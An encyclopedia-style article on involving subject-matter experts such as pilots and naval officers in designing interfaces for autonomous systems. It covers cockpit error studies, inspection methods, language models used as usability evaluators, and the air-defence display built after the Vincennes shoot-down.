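# Subject-matter experts in the design of interfaces for autonomous systems

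## Why designers of interfaces for autonomous systems need domain experts

A subject-matter expert, or domain expert, is someone with working experience of the task an interface supports, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller, a drone operator or a firefighter. Companies and armed forces ask these experts to help design the screens and controls of autonomous systems because the engineers and designers who build them have usually never done the job. The practice goes back to military aviation in the 1940s, when psychologists began asking pilots which dials they misread.

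An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out some actions without a command for each one. A drone that follows a stored route and corrects its own height is an example. The operator interface consists of the displays, controls and alerts a person uses to direct, monitor or override the system. Engineers call this person's work supervisory control. The operator sets goals, watches the automation and steps in when something goes wrong, instead of controlling the machine directly as a driver does when steering a car. For instance, an operator might give six delivery robots their destinations and watch for any that get stuck at a kerb.

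### How supervisory control differs from using ordinary software

The makers of a photo-sharing app can try two versions on the public and keep the better one, because the app has millions of untrained users and a wrong tap wastes only a few seconds. Little of this applies to a drone's ground station. Its users are few and busy, so a design team may meet only a handful of them. They have also had long training, which hides a good deal of bad design. A crew that has learned to ignore a meaningless warning, for example, may no longer think to complain about it. Newcomers' reactions are also a poor guide, since a screen that confuses an outsider may work well for a trained crew.

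Testers are least likely to see the events that matter most. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) quotes Bloomberg figures showing that the US Air Force's three largest drones had a combined 9.31 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2012. That was more than three times the average for the whole fleet, but still only one accident in roughly 10,700 hours of flying. In a two-hour test session, participants will see only uneventful flight unless someone who knows the job writes in an engine failure or a lost radio link.

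Operators can also find it hard to tell what the automation is doing. Aircraft automation runs in modes, and an aircraft can behave quite differently from one mode to the next. Crews still select the wrong switch and misread instruments, as they did in the 1940s, but the Flight Safety Foundation points out that they must now also avoid confusing one mode with another. *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (McDermott, Walker and colleagues, 2017) summarises 39 papers on people working with automation and sorts the advice into ten themes. These include observability, which means that the operator can see what the automation is doing and how far it has got, and predictability, which means that the operator can tell what it will do next. The paper also recommends directability, the power to redirect or override the automation, because people on the scene will inevitably have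 information about the situation that the automated system lacks.

### Three kinds of knowledge and two usability methods

Usability specialists know how to find and fix problems in interfaces, but they may know nothing about flying. Human factors specialists have studied how perception, memory, attention and workload affect people's performance with machines, so they can estimate how many alerts a pilot can deal with at once. Designers also need someone who has flown the aircraft to tell them which alert can wait when it is low on fuel.

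These categories describe knowledge more than job titles, and one person can have two kinds. Alexander Williams, who opened an aviation psychology laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1946, had served as both a psychologist and a naval aviator (Roscoe, 1997, *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*). Most teams have no one like him and must combine the knowledge of several people.

Usability specialists rely mainly on two methods, inspection and user testing. In an inspection, one or more reviewers go through the interface screen by screen and compare it with a list of general principles. Typical principles are that the screen should show the system's current state, that one word should always mean the same thing, and that an error message should give the cause and the remedy. Inspection is cheap, works on a paper sketch, and needs no users. It is also more useful in specialised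 fields than one might expect. *Processes Underlying Human Performance* (Bainbridge and Dorneich, 2010), a handbook chapter on aviation, argues that relatively few general principles underlie the huge mass of information about interface design. However, the chapter also treats context as a key concept, and a reviewer without domain knowledge lacks that context. "Show the current state" is sound advice, but a drone has a great many states, and choosing the dozen that belong on the main screen requires somebody who knows the work.

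In user testing, researchers watch people carry out set tasks with the interface, time them and count their errors. Planning the tests and judging the results both require domain knowledge. The tasks have to resemble the real work, including work under difficult conditions. Participants should be representative users, with skill, experience and working conditions similar to those of the eventual operators. A test on engineering students can show that the labels are legible, but not that an air traffic controller would trust the software during a storm. Someone also has to decide what counts as good performance. Two controllers can land the same twenty aircraft safely in different ways, and it takes a third controller to recognize that one of them left no margin for error.

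### One alert with two causes

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large armed drone that a pilot flies from a ground control station. Reaper pilots sometimes receive an alert that the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. Cook and Smallman, who interviewed 27 people with experience of unmanned vehicles, describe two situations that trigger this alert.

The same alert appears in two situations. In one, the aircraft is in "speed preference mode", so the automation temporarily disregards altitude and the aircraft later returns to its assigned height without the pilot's help. In the other, the speed lever in the ground station is not fully forward, a setting that saves fuel, and the aircraft will not correct itself. Pilots must check several other pieces of information on separate displays to tell which situation they are in, although the system already has the information needed to distinguish them.

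A usability specialist could identify some of the problems with this message from general design principles. It names a condition without its cause, doesn't indicate how urgent it is or what to do about it, and leaves the pilot to search other screens for that information. The specialist could report all of this without knowing what a Reaper is, and would probably recommend that the alert state the cause. But the specialist couldn't say what the possible causes are, because the message doesn't show that there are two or that one goes away by itself.

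A pilot can, and so can an engineer who has worked on the flight software, at least for the speed mode. But the engineer is less likely to know why a crew would leave the lever back, which display pilots check first, or how long they will wait for the altitude to recover before worrying. These details affect the design, as does nearby traffic. If another aircraft is flying 1,000 feet below, a pilot might want to know about even a brief loss of height, and would then prefer a quieter notice to a design that silences the alert whenever the aircraft will recover unaided. Only someone who has worked in shared airspace is likely to raise this at the design stage.

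The alert illustrates the kind of thing pilots know, but Cook and Smallman do not report how often it occurs or describe any case in which a pilot misjudged it. Measuring how much harm its ambiguity does would take flight records or a simulator trial.

### Five roles for an expert

A report that a team "involved pilots" leaves open what the pilots did. The same Reaper pilot could help with the altitude alert in five ways:

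- As a source of knowledge, the pilot explains the two causes and how crews tell them apart. The designers decide what to do about it.
- As a co-designer, the pilot shares in that decision, suggesting wordings and layouts and objecting to other people's.
- As an evaluator, the pilot examines a prototype and lists its faults, much as a usability specialist does in an inspection, but with flying experience as the yardstick.
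- As a test participant, the pilot flies simulated missions with the new alert while researchers record reaction times and mistakes. What counts is the pilot's performance, and opinions are secondary.
- As a judge, the pilot watches other people fly and scores how well they handled each deviation.

One person may take several of these roles, but some combinations make the evidence less reliable. A pilot who helped design an alert knows what every version of it means and presumably wants it to succeed, so that pilot's good results in a simulator are weak evidence that the alert works for others. A judge who knows which crews had the new interface may rate those crews generously. Some knowledge also goes out of date faster than the rest, so someone who stopped flying ten years ago may still be an excellent judge of airmanship but a poor source on this year's software.

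### Cockpit errors in the 1940s

One of the earliest repairs of this sort came from Alphonse Chapanis, who was not a pilot. In 1943 he was the only psychologist at Wright Field, an air force research base in Ohio, and had to find out why pilots of the B-17 bomber and two other aircraft types so often retracted the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. Roscoe, whose history rests largely on his own recollections, says Chapanis saw the problem immediately. The two controls were side by side and nearly identical. On the C-47 transport they were apart and worked differently, and C-47 copilots never made the mistake. The immediate remedy was to put a small rubber-tired wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge-shaped end on the flap control, and crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels by mistake. Chapanis hardly needed domain experience, because anyone who looked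 at the levers with the accident reports in hand could see the fault.

Other faults were not visible in the hardware, so psychologists had to ask pilots about them. Until then, Fitts (1949) complained in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, psychologists had usually "accepted the engineer's handiwork as a fait accompli" and concentrated on helping people adapt to it. Paul Fitts led the psychology branch that opened at Wright Field in August 1945, and late that year he and a colleague, Captain Richard Jones, began collecting pilots' accounts of their own errors. *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947) analysed 270 errors in reading instruments and understanding signals. A companion report covered 460 errors in operating controls, and pilots had again confused flaps and wheels (Walsh, 2022, *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*). A newspaper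 article of the period, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, summarises an air force study that was probably the same one. In that study, half the errors were operating the wrong control, and one error in eight was mixing up flaps and wheels.

For the instrument study, the psychologists interviewed 50 pilots one at a time, giving them the questions a day or so ahead, and recorded the answers on magnetic wire. They put the same questions to another 50 in groups of five to ten. They also received 524 written forms, 187 of which described an instrument error. The psychologists asked for a detailed description of a particular error that the pilot had made or had watched someone else make, and accepted only factual accounts, all of them anonymous.

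Thirty-six pilots described the same mistake, misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. Most of those who misread the instrument thought they were higher than they were. The standard altimeter covered about 40,000 feet in 20-foot steps, or some 2,000 intervals, using three pointers on a dial less than three inches across. A pilot who misread the 1,000-foot pointer got a believable number that was badly wrong. Errors with this and other instruments that need more than one turn of a pointer made up 18 per cent of the total. Another 17 per cent were reversals, in which the pilot read an instrument backwards and made the problem worse, for instance by steepening a bank instead of levelling the wings. In 125 of the 270 cases the person at fault was flying as first pilot, so beginners were not mainly to blame.

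The percentages cover only the errors that pilots remembered and were willing to report. Fitts and Jones received fewer usable accounts of instrument errors than of control errors. They suggested that pilots may have made fewer instrument errors, or that such errors often went unnoticed or were harder to remember. Pilots killed by their errors could not report them either. One pilot, whose copilot had nearly flown a B-25 into the ground at night, remarked that pilots were "pushing up plenty of daisies" after misreading their altimeters.

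In the interviews, the pilots identified the problem with the altimeter, but it took experiments to find out which display people read most accurately. Fitts and Jones thought that proper design could eliminate most of the errors, but only after a great deal of further research. They listed designs to try, such as a moving tape or a single pointer combined with a counter. Their colleague Walter Grether was already running experiments on alternative dials.

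Decades later, *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) described how researchers adapted the old questions for aviation, driving and computer use. The categories for control errors transferred well, and drivers' errors with controls closely resembled those of computer users. The categories for errors in reading instruments transferred less well, plausibly because misreading a display depends on what the reading means in a particular job, while pressing the wrong lever is much the same mistake anywhere. If so, outsiders should find faults in controls more easily than faults in displays.

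### Cognitive task analysis

Interviewing has become more systematic since then. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what experts notice, decide and remember while they work. It goes beyond asking for a description of the job, because experienced people leave out a lot, including checks they have made so often that they no longer think of them as checks.

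The critical decision method, now a standard form of cognitive task analysis, grew out of the procedure Fitts and Jones used, which Fitts called a critical-incident technique. The interviewer asks the expert to recall one difficult event, works out a timeline, and then goes back over it, asking what the expert saw at each point, what else it could have meant, and what a beginner would have done. For the altitude alert, the pilot would describe a particular flight on which it appeared, and the interviewer would ask which displays the pilot consulted and when the cause became clear. McDermott and colleagues suggest going through the same event again and asking how it would have gone with different automation.

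They pair it with the knowledge audit, a set of questions about different aspects of expertise that does not depend on a single incident. One of its standard questions is about the "big picture", the major elements of a situation that a person has to know and track. McDermott and colleagues propose asking instead about the major elements of what the automation is doing. They think the audit may suit systems still being designed, for which no operator has past incidents to recall.

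## Domain experts and usability specialists compared as evaluators

A design team can interview domain experts before a prototype exists. Once it has one, it can ask the same experts to inspect it and list its faults. Usability specialists normally do this inspection, so researchers have given both groups the same interfaces and compared the faults they listed.

In an early experiment, usability specialists who also knew the domain found more interface problems than those who did not. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, gave three groups a printed dialogue in which a customer of a telephone banking system tries to move $1,000 between two accounts and learns only at the last step that the function is unavailable. Of the 16 known problems in the dialogue, the 31 computer science students each found 22 per cent on average, the 19 usability specialists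 41 per cent, and the 14 specialists who also knew telephone interfaces 60 per cent. One problem was that callers had to press the # key after every entry, even when the system could tell that the entry was complete. It was noticed by 71 per cent of the specialists who knew telephone interfaces, but only 32 per cent of the specialists without this knowledge.

That extra expertise was in a type of interface, though, not in banking or anything else the customers did. Nielsen also compiled the 16 problems from his own reading and the evaluators' reports, without watching any customers. The experiment therefore shows how many of these problems trained people notice, but not how many would have troubled a caller.

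### The group-based expert walkthrough

Most inspection methods assume that the evaluator knows the general principles of interface design. Asbjørn Følstad, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, devised the group-based expert walkthrough for evaluators who have never studied them. Aalto University's *Group-based expert walkthrough* describes the procedure, which might run as follows for a screen in an ambulance:

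1. The team writes task scenarios and breaks them into steps. One scenario could be accepting a call, finding the address and reporting arrival.
2. The participants, all ambulance staff, go through the steps individually and note what would cause trouble and what works well.
3. They discuss the steps as a group.
4. At the end they discuss the whole design, rate the problems they found and suggest improvements.

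Screenshots or paper drawings are enough, so a team can do this before writing any software. The main difficulty is recruiting the right people.

*The Effect of Group Discussions in Usability Inspections* reports a pilot study in which potential users of a music website predicted usability issues alone and then discussed them in groups. A quarter of the issues that came out of the discussion were ones nobody had predicted alone, and the groups dropped or changed most of the individual predictions. These participants had no rank to defer to, however, and a crew may be slower to disagree when its captain is in the room.

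### Validity and thoroughness

Researchers usually score an inspection on two measures. Validity is the share of the reported problems that are real, and thoroughness is the share of the real problems that the inspector reported. Suppose user tests of the ambulance screen find 24 problems, and an inspector reports ten, six of which are among the 24. Validity is then 6/10, or 60 per cent, and thoroughness is 6/24, or 25 per cent. An inspector who reported only the most obvious fault would score 100 per cent for validity but about 4 per cent for thoroughness, so neither figure means much alone.

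In *The usability inspection performance of work-domain experts*, Følstad, Anda and Sjøberg (2010) used these measures to compare 15 domain experts with 12 usability specialists. Both groups did group-based expert walkthroughs, and the researchers judged their findings against the results of user tests. The domain experts' findings were as valid as the specialists' but less thorough. Følstad and colleagues concluded that, on average, two domain experts produced results of similar quality to those of one specialist. Using two domain experts in place of one specialist may be practical when the experts are office staff, but less so when only a few dozen people are qualified to fly the aircraft.

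Følstad's *Users' design feedback in usability evaluation* (2017), a review of 31 papers, reports that the domain experts in that experiment had a validity of 60 per cent and that the median thoroughness of a single expert was 25 per cent, the same as in the ambulance example. Pooling the lists of seven experts raised thoroughness to 70 per cent. If each expert had found a random quarter of the problems, seven lists would have covered about 87 per cent (1 − 0.75⁷). The actual figure was presumably lower because several experts noticed the same obvious faults and nearly everyone missed others. Pooling also combines the experts' false alarms, so the longer list takes more work to check.

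In other experiments that Følstad cites, usability specialists typically scored well below 50 per cent for validity and well above 50 per cent for thoroughness. Domain experts and usability specialists scored equally for validity when they inspected the same system, so the difference between experiments probably comes from the systems and the scoring, rather than from domain experts raising fewer false alarms.

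### Fewer problems, but more serious ones

An experiment that Følstad published in 2007 compared walkthroughs by domain experts and usability specialists on three applications, each for a specialised line of work. The domain experts reported fewer items, which could be either problems or design suggestions. But the domain experts' items received higher severity ratings on average, and the organisations developing the software gave them higher priority. The usability specialists found more of the general faults that would matter in any application.

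The two results are compatible because thoroughness counts every real problem once, whatever its importance. If the inspector in the ambulance example had found six problems that stop a crew from working and missed 18 badly worded labels, the score would still be 25 per cent. Measures of severity and priority would show that the six problems found were more important than the 18 missed.

Scoring evaluators against user tests may also put domain experts at a disadvantage, because a user test can confirm only the problems that its tasks bring out. In a study of a public-sector work system, Morten Hertzum found that users raised more problems with the system's usefulness in an open workshop than in a conventional test, whose rigid tasks and formal setting made it "biased toward usability at the expense of utility", as quoted by Følstad. For example, a paramedic might point out that an ambulance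 screen has nowhere to record a second patient. If every test scenario has one patient, no participant will encounter the problem, and the scoring will count the paramedic's correct remark as a false alarm. SINTEF's *FLAMINKO* (2009), a report on two development projects, raised doubts about the validity measure as the field applies it.

Priority is also an imperfect measure, because developers might rank domain experts' items higher simply because they come from the customer's side. Følstad thinks it more likely that developers value these items because they contain knowledge of the work that is hard to get elsewhere. The wider literature gives this some support. Nine of the reviewed papers described what kinds of problem each method found, and in six of them users' comments identified problems specific to the work that the other methods had missed. In two that showed no such advantage,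 the products were a spreadsheet and a program for electronic sticky notes, whose developers probably knew the work well enough themselves. Wherever the papers allowed a comparison, user tests or specialists also found problems that the users' comments had missed. For example, online gamers inspecting virtual worlds commented more on playability, while specialists found more faults in how the system was configured.

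### Cooperative usability testing

A team can also have the same person take a test and then help interpret it. Følstad and Hornbæk (2010) studied one such method, cooperative usability testing, in *Work-domain knowledge in usability evaluation*. The participant carries out tasks in the interaction phases, as in an ordinary test, and discusses what happened with the moderator in the interpretation phases. For example, a video might show an ambulance driver hesitating for ten seconds over a map. The driver could then explain that the address lacks an entrance number, and that crews usually have to ring the dispatcher for it.

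Følstad and Hornbæk tried the method on a handheld application for travelling sales staff and an in-vehicle system for emergency crews. They found that the interpretation phases produced explanations and redesign suggestions for problems already observed, and that a substantial proportion of the issues raised there were new. These discussions more often concerned missing functions and the organisation's requirements. The issues they raised influenced development as much as those found by watching people work.

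Going back through the tasks seems important because people forget. In an earlier study that Følstad reviews, participants interviewed without a memory aid reported only 53 per cent of the problems. Fitts and Jones had faced the same limit when they relied on pilots' memories of their errors.

SINTEF used both the walkthrough and cooperative testing in these two projects. The walkthrough was cheap but missed important problems that the tests revealed, and cooperative testing seemed preferable to ordinary testing. For a drone interface, this is a reason to have pilots fly in a simulator and to talk through the flight with them afterwards, even if they have already inspected the screens. It is also a reason not to use the two-for-one result to justify replacing testing with a larger panel of experts.

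Most of this work involved Følstad, who invented the walkthrough, wrote or co-wrote the papers on the main experiments, and reviewed the literature. The results agree, but they are less independent than the number of papers suggests.

### From work software to autonomous systems

The applications in these experiments helped people do their jobs and did not act on their own. The closest parallel is in forestry, where harvesting machines calculate how to cut each tree and operators overrule them when, for example, bark beetles have damaged the wood. *Employing a comparative evaluation of Heuristic evaluations with end-users and usability experts* (Silverbratt, 2022), a master's thesis, compared operators' findings with those of human-computer interaction students. The operators' findings scored higher for relevance, and the two groups found different types of problem. However, both groups inspected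 a phone app that shows operators how well their timber matched the order, not the harvester's controls.

An inspection of an autonomous system is harder to carry out and score. Screenshots show a display in one mode, but many difficulties arise when the mode changes. Rare events also distort the scoring. A Reaper pilot inspecting the altitude alert could correctly predict that crews will confuse its two causes. Unless a test scenario includes both causes, the tests will not confirm the prediction, and the pilot's validity score will fall.

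Developers' priorities are not a measure of safety. A development team might reasonably put a daily annoyance ahead of a fault that appears once in 10,000 flight hours, even if the rare fault could destroy the aircraft. None of the comparisons measured whether acting on domain experts' findings prevented accidents. For autonomous systems, they support only the claim that domain experts and usability specialists each notice important things the other group misses.

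### Language models as evaluators

Language models can now do some of the usability specialist's work, though the first results conflicted. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), GPT-4 outperformed the average human evaluator and could do better than five of them together. Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues got a much poorer result from a related model, GPT-4o, in *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025). They gave it 20 screenshots of a Brazilian public website about mining and compared its findings with 66 problems that three usability specialists had reported earlier. The model found only 14 of these (21.2 per cent). It also found 27 problems that the specialists had missed, but 24.3 per cent of the problems it reported were false positives.

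The 27 additions show that the specialists' list was an incomplete benchmark. They bring the total to 93 problems, of which the three specialists had found about 71 per cent and the model about 44 per cent. GPT-4o did worst on principles about flexibility, control and efficiency, which are difficult to judge from a still image, and some of its false positives were guesses about how the site would respond. Guerino and colleagues used a version from August 2024, so their figures are a poor guide to current models.

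Some later systems analyse screen recordings, which also show how the interface responds. *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such tool, meant for software engineers without much usability training. In *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which also used recordings, six reviewers with software engineering experience judged whether the model's findings were plausible, with three voting on each. Plausibility is a weaker test than validity, since a finding can sound plausible to an engineer and still be wrong about the work the interface supports. *UXBench* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a separate AI agent repairs the interface according to each model's report and the benchmark measures whether the interface improves. For a drone's ground station, somebody would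 still have to decide what counts as an improvement for the crew.

These tools mostly do the usability specialist's work of applying general principles to a screen. Whether they could also do the domain expert's work is a separate question. A model trained on manuals and accident reports could plausibly have more information about an aircraft than a usability specialist does, but a particular crew's habits and workarounds are less likely to be written down. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* covered only two common types of app and left specialised ones to later research.

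Other researchers use language models to simulate the users themselves. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) proposes these simulations to help with early design decisions, not to replace studies with people, and cites several studies in which models' answers differed from real people's. A ground station's designers would still need some of their few real pilots to check whether the simulation was accurate.

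## Naval officers and the air-defence display built after the Vincennes shoot-down

In the 1990s, US Navy researchers built a display with the help of experienced officers. They then measured how well teams of officers handled simulated air-defence problems with and without the display, whereas the comparisons of evaluators only counted the faults that people listed.

### Two mistakes in the Persian Gulf

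On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system used radar to detect and track aircraft automatically, but the captain decided whether to fire. His crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how a sailor checked the published flight schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone and the plane was late. Around the same time, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the captain turned the ship so sharply to aim another that loose objects flew around the combat information centre, where officers follow a battle on screens.

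The Vincennes team had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide whether to fire on the aircraft, according to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996). Five people at separate displays reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. The ship's data tapes later showed that it had been climbing. The displays did not show earlier altitudes, so anyone checking whether an aircraft was climbing had to remember the previous figure and compare it with the new one.

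The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Air Incident* (1988) that Navy investigators blamed the decision to fire on nerves after the gun battle, although the crew had trained with Aegis for a year. Psychologists who testified before Congress blamed the combination of stress and complex technology. The Navy set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, to work on training and displays.

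The programme also had to guard against the opposite mistake, because a display that only made officers slower to shoot would have left ships more vulnerable to real attacks. In 1987 the captain of USS Stark held fire on an approaching aircraft that he did not consider a threat, and its attack killed members of his crew.

### How officers judge an approaching aircraft

The researchers designed the display for two people, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who work as a pair. With complete information they would weigh about twelve variables for each aircraft, few of which are enough on their own to determine whether it is a threat. Officers generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are warier of one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly in between. An aircraft that slows down at low altitude may be taking aim, or it may have an innocent reason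 for slowing.

Kaempf, Wolf and Miller used cognitive task analysis to study how officers on Aegis cruisers make command decisions. They identified 183 decisions in 14 real incidents. Of these, 103 were assessments of the situation and 80 were choices about what to do. Only 20 of the choices were meant to end the incident. The rest were meant to get more information, manage resources or move into a better position.

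Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) summarise the analysis in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. In 87 per cent of the information exchanges involved in assessing a situation, officers matched its features to something they had experienced before. In 12 per cent they built a new story to explain facts that did not obviously fit together. When choosing an action, 94 per cent of the time they recognised an applicable tactic from the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how a ship may use force). In the other 6 per cent they worked out a more general strategy from past experience.

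Hutchins and colleagues give slightly different figures for the same analysis (87 and 13 per cent, 95 and 5 per cent). The difference hardly matters, but the rarer categories contain very few cases, about 13 of 103 assessments and four of 80 choices.

How often officers use a strategy is also a poor guide to its importance. A crew that mistakes an airliner for an attacking fighter may well be matching the aircraft's features to the wrong memory. Someone who stops to build a story, such as "this is the Dubai flight, running late", might save the airliner. The designers therefore had reason to support both strategies, even though officers used one far more often than the other.

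They also had evidence of officers' mistakes from a simulator study, in which six pairs of experienced officers worked through four 25-minute scenarios with the existing type of display. On average, the officers carried out half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. They confused track numbers, which identify each contact the system follows, for instance recalling 7003 as 7033. Some remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, the same error the Vincennes crew made, even though they were not in a gun battle. Others kept their first assessment of an aircraft whatever they learned later.

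### From findings to display modules

The designers built the track profile for feature matching. It plots the aircraft's path by altitude and distance from the ship, so an officer can see whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. It also outlines where the aircraft could hit the ship and where the ship could hit the aircraft. With the older displays, an officer had to remember, for example, that track 7022 had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier, read its current altitude of 10,000 feet and subtract, perhaps while following three other aircraft in the same way.

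The response manager helps officers choose a known tactic. It sits below the track profile and uses the same distance scale. Each bar represents a planned action, such as issuing a warning, and its ends mark the earliest and latest points at which the action would be effective. A line moves across the bars as the aircraft approaches, and the module records which actions the team has taken. The designers were responding to the simulator tests, in which most errors were actions officers had failed to take.

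The third module, the basis for assessment, helps officers build and test a story. It lists the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft, any missing information, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for example, the officer may have to assume that it is carrying a weapon. Seeing that assumption written down might prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to look. The designers hoped that showing contrary evidence would make people less likely to cling to their first explanation.

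The designers decided early that the software should support officers' judgement without automating it, and that it should not filter the data. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, explain this choice by distinguishing command displays from status displays. A command display tells the user what to do, such as engage an aircraft. An officer who has to answer for firing a missile must work backwards from the instruction to the reasons for it. A status display gives the reasons and leaves the conclusion to the officer. People who had tried earlier versions also wanted access to the raw data before deciding to engage.

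The software still labelled aircraft as threats or non-threats and ranked them by priority. These labels and rankings were advisory, so operators could reject them, but a ranking influences where a busy officer looks first.

Morrison et al. and Hutchins et al. both credit experienced officers with a large influence on the design, but neither group traces particular features to particular officers. The task analysis is therefore the clearest link between what the experts knew and what the display showed.

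### The experiment with eight teams

Eight expert teams each worked through four scenarios in the simulator, two with the existing displays alone and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order and gave every team training and two practice scenarios. The missions were peacekeeping patrols near a coast, with many ambiguous aircraft arriving in a short time.

At set points in each scenario, the researchers asked each team which tracks were of greatest tactical interest and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical tracks at the early and middle points. There was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the threats had become obvious by then.

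Another group of experts scored the teams' actions against the rules of engagement. With the prototype, teams were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. The prototype made no difference to how many aircraft they warned or how many they illuminated with fire-control radar, a step that can itself provoke a pilot. Morrison and colleagues had expected teams with a better picture of the situation to take such provocative steps later. Several of the experts argued that holding back can be the right decision near a coast. That may be true, but if neither more warnings nor fewer would count against the display, the number of warnings can't be used as evidence that it helped.

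Teams also talked less. They passed on sensor data less often, a statistically significant change, because officers could read much of it themselves. The amount of talk about what an aircraft intended did not change, although the researchers had thought teams might use the time saved to discuss it. The pattern of who spoke to whom also stayed the same. The share of talk about critical contacts rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

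About a fifth of all messages were requests for clarification or replies to them. The paper's abstract reports significantly fewer messages clarifying the tactical situation, but the detailed results are more mixed. Teams using the prototype asked less often about an aircraft's speed, altitude, electronic signals or identity. They asked just as often where a track was on the map and how an aircraft had responded to a warning, and the tested version helped with neither. This is some of the most persuasive evidence in the experiment, because a general boost from having a new screen, or from knowing that researchers were watching, would not easily reduce questions only on the topics the display covered.

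The sample was small, with only eight teams. The published tests on communications appear to treat the 32 runs as 16 pairs, two from each team. Pairs from the same team are not independent, so the evidence is closer to eight observations than to 16.

The officers rated the prototype highly, giving it an average of 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for usability. Observers who checked once a minute found them paying attention to it 66 per cent of the time, which suggests that they did not give high ratings just to be polite.

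### What the officers' feedback changed

The tested prototype had another module, called comparison to norms, which used a row of coloured squares to show how well an aircraft's speed, altitude and other features fitted the template for a known threat. This was the most literal application of the task analysis, since it performed the feature matching that officers did 87 per cent of the time. The officers didn't much like it or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it. The officers did use one part, a read-out of the aircraft's electronic signals, which they would otherwise have had to ask a colleague about. The revised display shows such information in its summary of each track.

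The task analysis had correctly described how officers think, but the designers could not tell from it which display would help. The track profile, also meant to support feature matching, was popular. A plausible reason is that it showed officers the aircraft's behaviour and let them do the matching themselves, while the coloured squares showed them the result.

Officers also asked the designers to combine the new display with the map, which had been on a separate system. The communications data supported this request, because teams had kept asking where tracks were. The revised version has its own map. Other common requests were for more control over the layout and for a priority list that showed more aircraft in a more graphic form.

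The officers also asked for commanders to be able to override the software's priorities and threat assessments. Morrison and colleagues took this to suggest that officers use an intermediate conclusion as a "stepping stone" to the next one. An officer might first decide that a track is probably an airliner and deserves low priority, and then interpret its radio silence on that basis. If the software keeps ranking the same aircraft as a top threat, the officer has to keep reasoning from a conclusion that the screen contradicts. The request for a longer priority list also suggested that officers judge each track in relation to the others.

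This is an inference from what officers asked for, and the experiment did not test it. The earlier simulator results also cast some doubt on it, because officers held on to a first assessment despite new information. An override could help when the officer is right and the software is wrong, but it could equally preserve an officer's early mistake as a setting. A cautious design would allow the override but continue to display the contrary evidence.

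### Experts as designers, users and judges

Experts advised on the display, used it in the experiment and supplied the standard the researchers used to score it. The five experts who identified the critical contacts were independent of the teams. Morrison and colleagues don't say whether any of these five had advised on the design, or whether the people who scored the teams' actions knew which runs had used the prototype.

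Even with no overlap between the groups, the scoring would be partly circular. The priority list was based on experts' ideas about which aircraft are dangerous, and the researchers scored teams on how closely they agreed with experts on that question. A team could have improved its score by reading from the list. Similarly, the response manager displayed the actions standing orders called for, and the scorers checked whether teams took the actions the rules of engagement required.

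The test was reasonable given the Navy's goal, which was a display that would lead officers under pressure to the answer experts would give with time to think. But such a test cannot detect a mistake that the experts share. If naval officers as a group were too ready to see an attacker, the display and the scoring could both reflect that bias, and the results would still look good.

In a simulator, whoever writes the scenario decides what each aircraft is, so the researchers could have counted how often teams fired on a neutral aircraft with and without the prototype. That would have been the measure closest to the Vincennes disaster, but the paper doesn't report it. Officers rated the basis for assessment highly as a way to avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft, but these ratings were opinions about a module they had just encountered.

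The experiment also didn't isolate the value of involving officers. It compared the existing equipment with and without the added display, and didn't test a display designed by engineers or usability specialists alone. Some of the improvement probably didn't depend on expert advice, because the investigation of the shoot-down had already exposed the missing altitude history, much as accident reports had led Chapanis to the wheel and flap levers. The response manager would probably have been harder to design without someone who knew which actions a ship takes against an approaching aircraft, and when. The researchers lacked the resources to measure each module's contribution separately, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the officers' knowledge and how much from the investigation.

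### A usability test of the revised display

Two years later, Schmorrow (1998) tested the revised version more conventionally in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*, using 12 naval officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, half of whom had served on Aegis ships. With no training on the display, they completed 84 per cent of the tasks, short of the 90 per cent target. The display also missed its target for ease of use but met the one for satisfaction, and all 12 officers said they had enjoyed working with it.

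Lack of training probably explains some of the difficulty. Most of the officers at first mistook the track profile for a chart of their own ship's weapons, and it received the worst ratings of any component. The trained teams in the earlier experiment, however, had found it very useful. Half of the officers failed to identify the potential threats correctly, though one objected that every track in the Gulf is a potential threat.

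Other problems were plain design faults. Seven of the 12 thought that the plus and minus buttons for the map were the wrong way round. Everyone had trouble with the alerts, which stayed open only while the user held down a button. When the software reordered the tracks by priority, the officer's selection could change too, which Schmorrow marked as potentially dangerous. A usability specialist with no naval experience could have found these faults. Følstad's domain experts tended to miss general faults of this kind, and these ones remained in a display that experienced officers had helped to design and then refine.

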